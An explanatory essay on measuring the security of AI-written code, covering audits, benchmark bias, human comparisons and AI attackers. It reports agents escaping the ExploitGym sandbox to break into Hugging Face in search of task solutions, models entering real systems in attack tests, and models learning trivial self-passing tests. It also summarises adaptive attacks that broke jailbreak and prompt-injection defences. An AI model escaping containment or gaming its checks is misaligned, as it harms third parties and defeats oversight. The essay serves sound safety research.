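Larger applications had more vulnerabilities. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1, and those with more than 20,000 averaged 12.4. However, vulnerabilities per thousand lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22. Large applications may be written more carefully, or auditors may search them less thoroughly. The share of applications with at least one vulnerability depends on their size, so the 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the applications are.

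The researchers also checked how much their auditors had missed. Two security experts who had not seen the reports audited 20 of the applications and found nothing new. The paper concludes that the miss rate is below 15%, using the rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. But *n* is the number of applications, so the limit applies to the share of applications in which such a review would find something new, not to the share of flaws missed. In a second check, the auditors found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used to teach security. The models may have remembered some of these, although the list included flaws disclosed after the models were trained. The count of 1,186 is best read as a minimum for these 200 applications.

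### Eight causes

Two researchers read the code, comments and commit history behind each vulnerability and sorted the causes into eight groups:

| Cause | Example | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | A page displays outside text without making it safe | 658 (55.5%) |
| Design meant for a demonstration | The program "encrypts" login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse | 174 (14.7%) |
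| Protection added to only part of the program | A new key check covers the new addresses but not 11 older ones | 110 (9.3%) |
| Repair that weakens security | To get round a login error, the agent adds a second login with a fixed password | 100 (8.4%) |
| Step left to the user | The user publishes database backups that the agent expected them to keep private | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten task | A note promises to add password checking later, and nobody does | 50 (4.2%) |
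| Invented technical fact | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist, and error handling hides the failure | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instruction | The project's guide tells the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher | 9 (0.8%) |

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from code that broke an unstated rule, which is the problem that tests of security by default are meant to measure. But 22% came from partial protections, careless repairs and forgotten tasks, which arise as a project changes. A benchmark that runs attacks against a program written from a single request would mostly miss these. The count for insecure instructions is probably too low, because the researchers could identify such an instruction only if it remained in the project's files.

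To find out what would have prevented the flaws, the researchers restored 70 earlier versions of the projects, each from just before a vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline used the GPT-5.6-Terra model, a standard harness and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each variation changed one thing, and each row of the table covers 210 runs.

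| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
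| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The detailed request produced the worst result. The researchers report that, in the logs, the agent followed such instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. The production request worked well for unstated rules, cutting the rate from 24.2% to 6.1%. Using the stronger model made no difference overall.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or comment instead of fixing it. The researchers looked only for the original flaw, as in benchmarks built from recorded vulnerabilities.

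### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Other researchers start from vulnerabilities that are already public. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 security advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 and linked 78 of them to AI-written code. For each advisory, it starts from the fix and traces the flaw back to a commit using git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line. It then searches that commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools and uses a language model to check whether the commit caused the flaw.

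The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More people were using coding agents, so the count would have risen even if the code's security had not changed. The count is also heavily influenced by one project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, which was the subject of five of the ten newest entries on the tracker's front page in late March.

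OpenClaw also shows that the method can miss many cases. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, said that OpenClaw appeared to be heavily vibe-coded and had more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm only about 20 cases because someone had removed most of the AI signatures. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao says that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the detected cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

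The tracker also needs a public repair to work from, and only 24% of the advisories had one. Vulnerabilities in somebody's own website, like those in the audit, rarely get a CVE. Git blame can also point to the wrong commit. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that tools of this kind struggle to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability. A missing check is especially hard to trace. The repair to the file-sharing service, for example, would add an ownership check, so there would be no faulty line for git blame to look up.

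Zhao calls the count of 78 a lower bound because the team doesn't know who wrote the code in the other cases. Zhao therefore rejects dividing 78 by 46,831 to conclude that AI causes fewer than 0.2% of vulnerabilities.

A useful rate would also need the amount of code that agents write, which is just as hard to count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code and 1,127,201 by Copilot's agent, and describes the Claude Code total as a minimum. It also found that human bug fixes followed AI commits less often than chance would predict. The paper attributes this to developers giving agents mostly maintenance work and bug fixes, so the result doesn't show that agents write better code than people doing the same work.

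### What the figures say about human code

The audit reports its results alongside OWASP's data on how many applications have each class of flaw. Broken access control affected 64% of the vibe-coded applications and 3.74% of OWASP's. According to the audit, these figures should not be compared directly, because the two sets of data cover different software and use different methods of detection. The audit used four AI auditors followed by expert review, which would probably find more flaws in OWASP's applications too.

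Other studies do include human code, but the people and the models rarely do the same task. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found more high-risk vulnerabilities in code from three models than in human code. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, object that the models received a function's name, inputs and description, all taken from the finished human code, so their task differed from the original programmer's. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also reports more scanner alarms for models than for people. Some of that difference is leftover debugging code, which the scanner found in one model's code nine times as often as in human code. Leftover debugging code is untidy and sometimes dangerous, but attackers often cannot exploit it.

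Even on identical tasks, whether AI-written or human-written code appears more secure can depend on the security oracle. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs by three older open models with 1,695 by people, all written for the same programming-contest problems.

| Method of checking | Human programs flagged | Model programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
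| cppcheck, a scanner | 45% | 34–46%, depending on the model |
| clang-tidy, a scanner | 59% | 28–34%, depending on the model |
| Sanitizers, which detect memory and arithmetic errors as a program runs | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| ESBMC, which searches mathematically for inputs that cause an error | 60% | 57% |

The sanitizers give the clearest evidence against the models, because they report errors that actually occurred. After adjusting for program length and test results, Mahmud and colleagues found that the models' programs had about twice the odds of such an error as the human programs. But they compared unfiltered attempts by the models with human programs that the contest had accepted. People's rejected attempts might have contained more errors than the accepted ones.

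### Why recorded vulnerabilities cannot rank people and models

Benchmarks built from recorded vulnerabilities include a task only if an exploit succeeds against the original human code, so the human code scores 0% by construction. The best agent's joint pass rate of 25.1% on Wu and colleagues' tasks doesn't show whether AI does better or worse than people, because nobody has asked a second group of programmers to write the same code.

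Suppose a typical programmer introduces a flaw at place *i* in a program with probability *h*ᵢ. Places where somebody did so enter the benchmark, so each place's chance of selection is proportional to *h*ᵢ. If new programmers of the same ability wrote the code at the selected places, the expected share with a flaw would be

Σ *h*ᵢ² / Σ *h*ᵢ.

If programmers go wrong 1% of the time at 900 easy places and 40% of the time at 100 hard ones, they introduce 9 flaws at the easy places and 40 at the hard ones, an overall rate of 4.9%. At those 49 flawed places, other programmers with the same error rates would introduce a flaw (9 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.4) / 49 = 33% of the time, and so would a model with those error rates. The model would look three times as good as people when compared with the original code, which is flawed at all 49 places, but almost seven times as bad when compared with the programmers'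 overall rate of 4.9%.

The first of these comparisons was *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022). The researchers took 152 places where people had written a recorded C or C++ vulnerability, deleted the code from that point on, and let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about 33% of cases and the official fix in about 25%. In the remaining 42% it wrote something else, which could have had flaws of its own. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. The example's figures are invented, but they show that Copilot could be exactly as bad as people and still get a result of 33%.

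The audit's replayed tasks have the same problem, although they compare AI agents with other AI agents. The original agents had introduced all 70 vulnerabilities, so GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of 25.7% doesn't show that it is more secure than they were.

### Programmers with and without an assistant

Controlled studies avoid this selection by giving the same task to people with and without AI. In an early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave five small security tasks to 47 people, mostly students. The 33 who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Other early studies had different results. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues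 describe one with 58 students that found at most 10% more critical security bugs with Codex, and one with 25 participants in which Copilot improved security only on the harder problem.

The largest recent study found no clear effect of AI assistance on software security. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 developers through the freelance platform Upwork to build part of a small web application with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked all the developers to keep security in mind. The table covers the 138 programs that worked.

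| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The average program had 1.8 of five possible protections when written without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077), though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Programmers with more experience wrote more secure code.

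The first column is the closest thing to a human baseline for the audit. At least 96% of the working programs that people wrote without AI had a vulnerability, compared with 91% of the vibe-coded applications. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Jost and colleagues chose a task in which these five flaws are likely and checked every program for each of them. Still, the 91% figure alone isn't evidence that people would have done better. The people in this study are also much like those the owner of the file-sharing service might have hired instead of using an agent.

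People who wrote code without AI avoided SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting, as models do in Veracode's tests and on *BaxBench*. Egli and Balebako saw a similar pattern in a small trial, where security errors depended more on the exercise than on the model, and the human solutions seemed to contain the same errors. Some weaknesses that testers attribute to AI may be common mistakes in that kind of code, whoever writes it.

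Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. On the harder task, connecting a program to a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the programs in either group was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Because every program failed this standard, it can't show which group wrote more secure code. Only two developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot.

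These experiments studied people using AI assistants that are now old. Copilot ran on GPT-4o in Mousavi and colleagues' study. None of the experiments tested a current coding agent that writes a whole application by itself.

### A fair comparison

A small first step would be to run the audit's procedure on human-written web applications of similar size and purpose. The applications would have to date from before coding agents became common, because *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that collections of recent code assumed to be human-written contain agents' work. The testers would also need each application's first public version, since years of repairs would make the human code look better. They would have to put these old versions back online to attack them.

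An experiment would give a firmer answer. The testers would choose the tasks before anyone wrote code, without regard to who had failed at them before. They would assign each task at random to programmers without AI, programmers with a coding agent, and agents working from the specification alone. Everyone would get the same functional tests and the same specification, which would not mention security. Egli and Balebako call such a design "species-fair". It still requires some judgement, because people may assume they should hand in a program, while a model needs to be told. The testers would also need to supervise the participants, since Jost and colleagues had to exclude seven people from the group without AI for using it.

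The builders should be able to stop when they would normally deliver the program, because that is the version a customer would receive. The testers would record the time and money each builder spent, and count unfinished programs as failures.

The same attackers would then attack every program with the same budget, without knowing who wrote it. They could come from a build-and-attack contest, in which teams write programs and then attack each other's. The classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* told five agents apart with a score of 97.2%, using features such as commit patterns and code style. To hide the author, the testers would therefore have to remove the project history and comments, and standardise the formatting. Any AI attackers should come from several companies, in case a model overlooks the flaws that it tends to write.

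The main result would be each group's joint pass rate, along with the number and severity of flaws in each program, which would still separate the groups if almost every program failed. By a simple calculation, the study would need about 330 programs per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between joint pass rates of 25% and 35%. Because results depend so much on the task, it would be better to use 110 tasks, with three builders per group for each task, than ten tasks with 33.

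If each task took a person two days, the two groups of programmers would need about 10,600 hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at $100 an hour. Having an expert attack each of the 990 programs for one day would cost another $800,000.

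## Can an AI attacker serve as the measuring instrument?

Hiring human experts to attack programs is expensive, and testers would have to pay them again for every new generation of models. AI agents could probably do the work for less, and could attack the same program many times. But the number of programs an agent breaks depends on its skill as well as the programs' security, so testers need a way to separate the two. Researchers at the University of Maryland faced a similar problem in 2015, when they began running contests in which programmers attacked one another's software.

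### Build it, break it, fix it

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) reports on three of these contests, with 156 teams in all. Most teams came from an online cybersecurity course whose students averaged ten years of programming experience. Each contest had three phases, each about two weeks long. Teams first built a program to a specification that stated its security goals. Other teams then studied the finished programs, including the source code, and submitted test cases that demonstrated bugs. Finally, the builders repaired their programs.

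One contest asked teams to write programs that logged who entered and left the rooms of an art gallery. Only someone with a secret token was supposed to be able to read or change the log. The organisers gave attackers log files from each program but withheld the tokens and, for some files, the list of recorded events. To prove a leak, an attacker submitted what they believed a log contained. The contest's software opened the file with the token and accepted the claim if the contents matched. For an ordinary bug, the attacker submitted a test case, which the software accepted only if the team's program failed it and a reference program passed it.

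A mandatory functional test was worth *M* points to the builders. For each distinct bug, they lost *M*/2 if it affected only correctness, *M* if it was a crash that violated memory safety, and 2*M* if it broke a security goal. The attackers gained what the builders lost, but teams that found the same bug split the points. With *M* = 100, if four teams found the same security flaw, the builders would lose 200 points and each attacking team would gain 50. Attackers could also submit only a limited number of test cases per program. Both rules encouraged them to examine many programs and look for flaws that others would miss.

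Many test cases can expose the same flaw, and the organisers had no automatic way to recognise duplicates. They left this to the builders, who had a reason to identify them. If a single repair fixed several test cases, and a judge agreed that it corrected only one mistake, the builders lost points only once. One full-time organiser and two part-time judges could run the whole contest this way. In the gallery contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. The software rejected 15,314, and the builders addressed 2,252 of the rest with 375 repairs. The other 7,230 were never repaired, so the number of distinct flaws they represent is unknown. Some teams with no chance of a prize had skipped the repair phase.

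Programs in C or C++ were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in statically typed languages that prevent memory errors. In an earlier paper with the same title, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) attribute almost all of the extra insecurity in the 2015 contests to memory flaws. The teams chose their own languages, so the contests don't isolate the effect of language. The result also depends on what the attackers looked for. Parker and colleagues point out that attackers may have skipped flaws that take more effort to exploit, such as weak random numbers. Teams that had built a qualifying program found more security flaws than teams that had not.

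### Agents as builders, attackers and judges

Coding agents could take each of these roles. One agent would write a program from an ordinary request, another would attack it, and the first would then repair it. Several recent projects have tried parts of this.

In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent writes a new feature with a hidden bug, and its opponent has to fix the bug without breaking the feature. *Peer Pressure* (2026) has a model insert a chosen class of weakness into existing code to train and test automated reviewers. Both projects test how well models handle deliberate flaws, which may differ from the ones a model introduces by accident. In *CodeClash*, agents develop whole codebases that compete over several rounds, but the competition is not about security.

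Other projects cover the repair phase. In *RvB* (2026), one agent attacks a system and reports its findings, and a second agent repairs the code and checks that the service still runs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same setup and also measures how often a repair blocks legitimate users, which any contest with AI repairs would need to check.

The judge is harder to replace, because an AI-written application usually has no reference program to compare it with. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a practical solution. They wrote 495 probes for 13 existing Android applications, and each probe checks whether one security rule still holds after an attack.

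For example, the home-automation program Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Only the official app should be able to report the phone's location, so a probe checks whether the location on the server has changed. One agent discovered that Home Assistant accepted location reports from any app on the phone. The probe detected the attack even though nobody had reported the flaw.

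Testers could probe the file-sharing service in a similar way. They would store a file containing a random secret in one customer's account and give the attacker a different account. If the attacker produced the secret, the ownership rule would have failed, whether the leak came from the download link, the preview or the search page.

Rules specific to each application were essential. All 124 successful runs in the study triggered an application-specific probe. General probes, for problems such as crashes, were active in 80 of those runs but never triggered. An attack benchmark that counts only crashes would probably have missed all 80.

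Zhang and colleagues recognise duplicates by replaying each successful attack on a version of the application with one known flaw repaired. If the attack stops working, it used that flaw. This is the same idea as the repair phase of the Maryland contests. It doesn't rely on builders who want their points back, but it requires a correct repair for every flaw.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

According to Jha and colleagues, most benchmarks of AI-assisted programming still use static attackers, which try the same attacks however the target is built. Suppose a model writes the file-sharing service with long random codes instead of consecutive file numbers. The stored attack that changes 1040 to 1041 then fails. An attacker who adapts would look for a place where the codes leak, notice that the search page lists the codes for other customers' files, and use them to download the files. Both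 versions of the service lack the ownership check, but a static test would detect the problem only in the version with consecutive numbers.

The clearest evidence for adaptive testing comes from a neighbouring field, the defence of language models against attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop hostile text in a document or web page from taking control of a model. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12, most of them with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

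The researchers' automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Two of the defences make it clearer to the model which text to trust. Stored attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and they succeeded in every scenario the researchers gave them.

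Ordinary software may not fail as dramatically as language models do. A language model accepts any text and can respond differently to small changes in wording, whereas a correct ownership check rejects every request from the wrong customer. But more thorough exploits lowered the scores of the same *BaxBench* programs, even though those exploits were not adapted to each program.

### Putting the attacker and the budget into the score

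A security score from an AI attacker should specify who attacked and how hard they tried. Let *b*(*P*; *A*, *B*) be the probability that attacker *A* breaks program *P* within attack budget *B*. The attacker includes the model, its harness and instructions, and any access it has, such as the source code or a customer account. The budget includes time, tokens and the number of attempts. For *n* programs, the joint pass rate against this attacker is

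*S*(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ (1 − *b*(*P*ᵢ; *A*, *B*)),

where *w*ᵢ is 1 if program *i* works and 0 if it doesn't.

Agents don't make the same choices every time, so testers have to estimate *b* by running the attacker several times on each program. One run per program gives the average but doesn't show how the risk is distributed among programs. Suppose an attacker breaks 40 of 100 programs in a single round. It might always break those 40 and never the other 60, or it might have a 40% chance of breaking each program. After a second independent round, the number of programs broken at least once would still be 40 in the first case but about 64 in the second.

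The budget can also change which model looks more secure. Suppose an attacker breaks 20% of one model's programs in an hour and 60% in ten hours, while for a second model it breaks 30% and 40%. The first model looks more secure after one hour but less secure after ten. Testers should therefore publish a budget curve, which shows the share of programs broken as the budget grows.

Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because the goal is to find out whether a defence works at all. The owner of the file-sharing service also needs to know how much effort an attack would take, since a flaw that takes an hour to find is a more immediate danger than one that takes a year. A budget curve helps answer both questions, but only up to the largest budget the testers are willing to pay for.

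### When the attacker improves

Suppose last year's attacker broke 40 of 100 working programs, and a new attacker breaks 65 of the same 100. The score, which is the share of programs that survive, falls from 60% to 35% although the code has not changed. If testers replaced the attacker and the programs at the same time, they could not tell which one caused a change in the score.

To separate them, testers need to keep the old programs and the old attacker. Suppose a new coding model then writes another 100 working programs, with these results:

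| | Broken by the old attacker | Broken by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's 100 programs | 40 | 65 |
| This year's 100 programs | 28 | 50 |

Both attackers break fewer of the new programs than of the old ones, so the code has improved against each of them. Someone who compared only the published scores, 60% last year and 50% this year, would wrongly conclude that the code had become less secure.

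A frozen attacker, whose model, harness and settings never change, is useful for tracking progress over time. Testers can preserve one more reliably if they have a copy of the model's weights, because a company can withdraw or alter a model it hosts. But the frozen attacker will gradually fall behind real attackers, and developers may learn to defend against the attacks it tends to use. Testers therefore also need the strongest current attacker to estimate present risk.

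Reference programs with known flaws can show how often a particular attacker misses a flawed program. If an attacker breaks 80% of the reference programs and 40% of the new ones, the true share of new programs that are insecure may be about 0.40 / 0.80 = 50%. This correction works only if the flaws in the reference programs are as hard to find as the flaws in the new ones.

That condition can fail badly. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one agent broke 75% of the image-classifier defences from a teaching course but only 13% of those from real research projects. If the same rates held for software and an attacker broke 10% of new programs, correcting with the course rate would put the insecure share at 13%, while correcting with the research rate would put it at 77%. Another agent broke fewer of the course defences (54%) but more of the research ones (21%), so which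 agent looked stronger also depended on the targets.

### When every attack fails

An attacker may try 20 times to break a program and fail each time. If *p* is its chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%. The 3/*n* rule of thumb gives a similar figure, 15%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attacker's chance of success per attempt, with the same budget each time, is below about 15%.

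This is weak reassurance, because an attacker whose success rate per attempt was at the exact limit of 13.9% would have a 95% chance of breaking the program with another 20 attempts. To bring the limit down to 1%, testers would need about 300 failed attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. If an agent keeps trying the same idea, 20 runs provide little more information than one. The limit doesn't apply to a stronger attacker, or to one with more time per attempt. If all 20 failures are against one program, the limit applies only to that program. If the attacker instead tries 20 randomly chosen programs once each, the limit applies to its average chance of success across the group they were chosen from.

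### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between two attackers' findings can provide an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first attacker finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. Together they have found 38. The second attacker found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 findings imply a total of 50:

*N* = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50.

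About 12 flaws would then remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

The formula assumes that a flaw found by one attacker is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. If both attackers notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, if the program had another 30 flaws that neither attacker could recognise, the true total would be 80, but the findings and the estimate would stay the same. The estimate is too high if one attacker looks mostly for memory flaws and the other for missing permission checks, because their findings then overlap too little.

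AI attackers seem to have similar strengths. Zhang and colleagues tested five agents, which found 19 flaws between them. All five found the same four, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. This pattern would also appear if some flaws were simply easy to find, even if the agents had no shared blind spots. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because it includes some code samples on which every model tested failed, even those specialised in security. Testers should therefore treat an estimate from two AI attackers as a likely minimum, and add a human expert or a different kind of tool to look for what the models miss.

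### The same model on both sides

A model that attacks its own code may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a logic solver to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable, then asked the model that had written each piece to review it. The models recognised 70 of the pieces as vulnerable and missed the other 19. The experiment doesn't show whether another model would have done better.

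Training can make the problem worse. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained to write both code and tests can learn to write trivial tests that its own code will pass. The paper instead trains two models, rewarding one for code that passes tests and the other for tests that expose defects.

Testers can check for favouritism by having every attacker attack every model's programs. Suppose models X and Y produce these invented results:

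| Programs written by | Broken by attacker X | Broken by attacker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | 50% |
| Model Y | 55% | 45% |

Whether X or Y is the attacker, the attacker's own programs look more secure than the other model's. Averaged over both attackers, X is slightly ahead, with 45% of its programs broken compared with 50% for Y. A benchmark with only one attacker would unfairly favor the model that shares the attacker's weaknesses.

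*CyberDual* (2026), which studies AI attackers and AI code reviewers, proposes a similar grid for an open competition. The organisers would fix the budgets, retry rules, models, harnesses and tools in advance, and publish the number of excluded cases. They would also calculate uncertainty by project, because ten attacks on one project provide less evidence than ten attacks on different projects.

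Even a grid cannot remove a blind spot that all the models share. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given identical requests wrote code with largely the same flaws, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. Attackers from several companies may therefore be less varied than their number suggests.

### Harnesses and refusals

An attacker's results can depend more on its harness than on its model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a system around a very small, 1.2-billion-parameter model and tested it on a program with nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine, but without the hand-built components, the same model could not demonstrate any of them with a crash. A tester who reported only the model's name would leave out most of what produced the result.

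A harness built for known flaws may also do much worse on unfamiliar programs, so testers should develop it on programs other than the ones they score. They should publish the exact version, since even a small change to the tools or instructions creates a new attacker.

Refusals are another source of error. Both Claude models in Zhang and colleagues' study sometimes refused to continue the attack (Claude Opus 5 in 42.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.0%), although the researchers had special permission from Anthropic for security work. If testers count a refusal as a failed attack, the attacker's safety rules make the program look more secure. Leaving those runs out could also mislead, because some refusals came after the agent had already saved a working exploit. The best solution is to report refusals separately and use an attacker that completes the authorised tests.

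### False reports

An agent's claim that it has broken a program needs to be verified. In the audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, verification removed 44% of the distinct findings from four AI auditors. Language models can also be poor judges of whether an attack succeeded. When Riegler and colleagues tried 225 attacks meant to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4, a model acting as judge classified 40% as successful, but people who checked the answers found no usable harmful content in any of them.

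Probes reduce this problem because they check what happened to the application. To test for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues replayed a do-nothing attack in every combination of application and attack setting, and no probe triggered. Their probes also read from parts of the system that the attacker could not simply overwrite with false evidence.

The attacker can also change the program it is testing. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that an agent may report a vulnerability that it introduced itself, or miss one that it accidentally repaired. Testers can prevent the first error by replaying each exploit on a clean copy of the program. The second error is harder to detect, but starting each attempt from a fresh copy confines it to one run.

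People still need to review a sample of the accepted breaks, particularly for rules that depend on what the owner wants. They should also examine some failed runs, since an attacker may have found a real flaw that no probe covers.

### What the attacks would cost

The study by Zhang and colleagues involved 500 runs of up to two hours each, or up to 1,000 hours of agent time. A test with 100 programs, three attackers and five attempts per attacker on each program would need 1,500 runs. If each run cost $20, the test would cost $30,000. Having an expert spend a day on each of the 100 programs would cost about $80,000 in total, at $100 an hour.

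Preparing the targets may cost more. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) describes preparing human-written systems by installing libraries, starting servers, filling databases, reproducing a vulnerability and checking its repair. Writing probes adds to this work. Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 38 per application, so 100 different applications would need 3,800 at that rate.

Testers can reduce this work by having many models write the same application and designing probes that work from the outside. They can write a probe that looks for one customer's secret in another customer's account without knowing how the program stores its files. Probes that read a database directly, for example to find unprotected passwords, would still need adapting to each program.

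### Keeping the attack inside the test

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an attack test called ExploitGym and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work without internet access but got out through a shared service for installing software. They broke into Hugging Face partly to look for solutions to their tasks.

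ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI concluded that the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks was one cause of the incident.

This is a particular danger for tests of AI-written software, because the attacker's task is impossible if the program is secure. More of these tasks will be impossible as coding models improve, so the instructions should let the agent finish by reporting that it found nothing, and testers should not reward it for continuing regardless of the consequences.

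Anthropic has described four other incidents, in which Claude models entered real systems during attack exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Correct configuration is therefore not enough if the design of the test is too permissive.

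Newer models are not yet reliable enough to run without isolation. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%. Anthropic has also added a test that gives the model an exercise with no permitted solution. Benchmark developers could use a similar test to screen an AI attacker before giving it real targets.

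The Maryland contests ran each submission on a fresh virtual machine with no network access. Tests with an AI attacker need the same isolation, with no services or passwords shared between runs. If the application normally sends email or takes payments, testers can connect it to local imitations of those services. They also need a monitor that can stop a run. OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure, but testers would have to check whether such safeguards also weaken the permitted attack.

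### What a proof could add

A machine-checked proof can establish something that no number of failed attacks can, namely that a program follows a particular rule for every possible input. For the file-sharing service, the rule might be:

For every customer *u*, every file *f* and every sequence of requests, if *u* receives the contents of *f*, then *u* owns *f* or the owner has shared *f* with *u*.

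A proof of this statement would cover the download link, the preview, the search page and the ZIP export, and it would apply to attackers of any skill and budget. Nasr and colleagues note that formal definitions of security normally cover all attackers that satisfy certain assumptions, such as a limit on computing power.

A benchmark could combine proofs and attacks. The unbroken programs give an upper bound on the share that follow the rule, and the proved programs give a lower bound. If attackers break 40 of 100 programs and testers can prove the rule for 25 others, the true share lies between 25% and 60%. The other 35 programs remain undecided, because a program can lack a proof without having a flaw.

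The testers could keep the rule hidden from the coding agent and try to prove that the code obeys it after the agent finishes. The benchmark would still measure whether the agent supplied the protection by default. Asking the agent to write the proof as well would be a different test, because the request would have to state the rule.

Parker and colleagues used LWeb to build the website that ran the Maryland contests. LWeb is a framework that checks at run time that users can reach only their own information, and a machine-checked proof shows that it enforces this rule correctly. The file-sharing service needs much the same guarantee. But LWeb can enforce the rule only if the programmers correctly specify which information belongs to whom.

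A proof also depends on its assumptions about everything outside the proved code. Even if the program enforces the ownership rule, a misconfigured server could publish the storage folder, or an attacker could log in with a stolen password. A proof about file contents doesn't cover file names, which can also reveal private information, unless the rule mentions them.

A formal specification can be incomplete for the same reasons an ordinary request can. One based on the documentation and tests of Next.js would have left out the cache rule that was missing from vinext, its AI-written replacement, so a proof would have certified vinext without the rule. For the file-sharing service, somebody still has to decide whether a customer's accountant may open a file that the customer has not explicitly shared.
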